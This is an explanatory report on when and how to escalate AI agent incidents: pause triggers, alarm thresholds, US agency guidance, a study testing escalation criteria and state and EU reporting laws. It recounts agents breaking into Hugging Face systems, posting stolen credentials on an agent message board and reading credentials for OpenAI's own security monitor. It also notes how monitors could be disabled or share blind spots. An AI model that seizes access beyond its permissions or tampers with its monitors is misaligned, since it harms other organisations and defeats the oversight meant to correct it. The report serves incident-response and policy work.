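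These crews have clear criteria, instruments that show when the criteria are met, and the authority to act. The remaining obstacle may be experience, since nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing. If one stable approach in ten million led to an accident and unstable approaches were 20 times as dangerous, a pilot could continue every unstable approach for a whole career and almost certainly never see the difference. Each safe landing also makes the rule seem less necessary.

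The same could happen to OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Responders who clear fifty severe alerts without harm may become quicker to clear the next. Staff in MERIT's hospitals also often failed to call the emergency team when patients met the criteria. A company can count how often staff override a trigger and have someone else review each case, including those that ended well. If the reviewers agree with nearly every override, the criteria are probably too sensitive and the company should change them.

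Deciding when to change thresholds is harder. A threshold that looked sensible in March can seem too cautious in July, when it's about to stop an expensive test, and the people who would lose the test can find reasons to raise it. In the CUSUM example, raising the alarm level from 6 points to 8 just as the score reaches 6 delays the alarm by 1.7 intervals on average in a serious case. A team that makes three such increases in one evening more than doubles the total delay, although each change looks small.

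Changing the scoring during an incident is sometimes correct, for instance when someone discovers that a detector is broken. A workable compromise is to remove that detector's points but leave the alarm threshold unchanged until the incident is over. The team can then test a new threshold on old records, including those of harmless episodes.

### Agents faster than the clock

At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows that Hugging Face's system disclosed confidential settings three minutes later, and that its credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload. At 05:04, a responder paged when the dataset was uploaded would still have had a minute left to decide whether the alert was false.

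Human response is too slow for the attack itself, but it was fast enough for the signs before it, since the staff who found the message board on 27 June had two weeks to act. Both kinds of trigger are useful, but at different stages.

In the fast stage, software could pause the agent first, and people could use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. The cost rule supports pausing first when a short pause is cheap. If stopping one agent for half an hour costs $500 and might avert a $1 million loss, the threshold is 0.05%, so pausing is worthwhile if more than one alert in 2,000 is real. Ending a training run that has cost millions of dollars requires a much higher probability. OpenAI says it is working toward such tiered responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the final goal.

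An automatic trigger is only as reliable as the monitor behind it. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool, but agents with access to a monitor might be able to disable it. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. If a monitoring model has the same blind spot as the model it watches, adding more copies of the monitor will not help catch what it misses.

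### The US agencies' practices

In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary advice on these problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from the national standards institute, the signals intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It lists ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. (The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.)

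The guidance recommends that companies set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance. They should have a policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, systems that can enforce it automatically, and a way to quickly block or end an agent's activity. They should also rehearse these responses, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Whether to let agents resume was the most important decision in the replay. CyberScoop reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain the models under test.

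The agencies advise companies to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work in their guidance. This leaves the hardest part, setting the criteria, to the companies. A company could therefore follow the guidance and still set its criteria so high that the events of June would never have met them.

A "control incident" requires significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. Misbehavior caused by hidden instructions on a web page counts as instructed, so it is a different kind of incident. This distinction helps investigators afterward, but an engineer who has just seen an agent try a stolen password can't yet know who or what prompted it. An on-call trigger should therefore depend on the action and leave the cause until later.

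NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organizations that use these systems to adopt the practices, but there is no penalty for not doing so. More detailed advice may come, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the institute's general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response as an area for future work.

### Testing criteria on ten incidents

Few people have checked whether written criteria would pick out the right AI incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria and tried them on ten incidents. Their framework is for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, a much bigger step than pausing a test.

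The criteria form a flowchart. The first is whether AI helped cause the incident, and the second is whether the subject is excluded, as military uses may be. Under the third, some events escalate immediately, even if no harm has followed. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer losing control of a model. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The rest cover the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be undone, and near misses.

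| Result | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | Alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; failure to report a dangerous user |

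The grouping criterion mattered for the deepfakes. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed to escalate, but all of them together rated 4 or 5. Grouping adds up harms in the same way that the accumulating score adds up warning signs.

That result is less firm than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues also say that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. Whether these incidents escalate therefore depends partly on the assessor's judgment.

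The framework's escalation criteria excluded the ricin plot at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. People often don't know this early in an incident, so a trigger that depends on knowing it will tend to fire late. The criteria also excluded the case of a dangerous user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities. This alleged failure to escalate fell outside the framework because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it.

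Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria and had no independent list of correct answers to check the results against. Their ten cases are well-known incidents, not a sample of everyday alerts. The exercise can show where criteria fail, but not how many incidents they would miss or how many false alarms they would cause.

Gomez and colleagues' most useful proposal concerns harms with no clear beginning. They suggest that companies escalate when the rate or severity of such a harm rises abnormally above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. A trigger that fires whenever the harm exists would fire constantly, since OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A cumulative score is well suited to detecting an abnormal rise, but someone must first measure the baseline, and companies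 would need to agree on what to count.

### Laws that wait for harm

Legal triggers determine when a company must tell a government about an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the main ones.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
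| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

California's SB 53 and the AI Act differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions of an incident, but the definitions matter more. Gomez and colleagues point out that both laws mostly require harm to have happened already. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm. The one trigger they found in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

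Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. Agents had broken into another company's production systems and taken its credentials, but nobody had died or been injured. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in California, New York or Illinois. New York and Illinois have shorter reporting deadlines, but these will make no difference to incidents that don't meet the threshold.

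It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act required a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, so it arguably did not. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

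One reason to tie legal duties to harm is that a death or a billion dollars of damage is hard to dispute. A duty to report anything "potentially dangerous" would leave companies to judge their own cases and could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Other fields take a middle approach by naming specific events that must be reported. The World Health Organization's rules, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. An AI law could similarly require companies to report when an agent enters another organization's systems without authorization, which is about as easy to verify as a death and happens earlier.

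None of these laws would have helped the on-call staff on 27 June, since even a 24-hour deadline is far too slow to stop an incident in progress. But reporting can help other organizations learn about incidents sooner. If OpenAI had told other developers in June that isolated agents were building message boards, a team elsewhere that found one would have started from a higher estimate of the risk.

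GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. It also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, because companies that expect a lawsuit have a reason to delay reporting. Developers would learn from near-miss reports which signs have preceded trouble.
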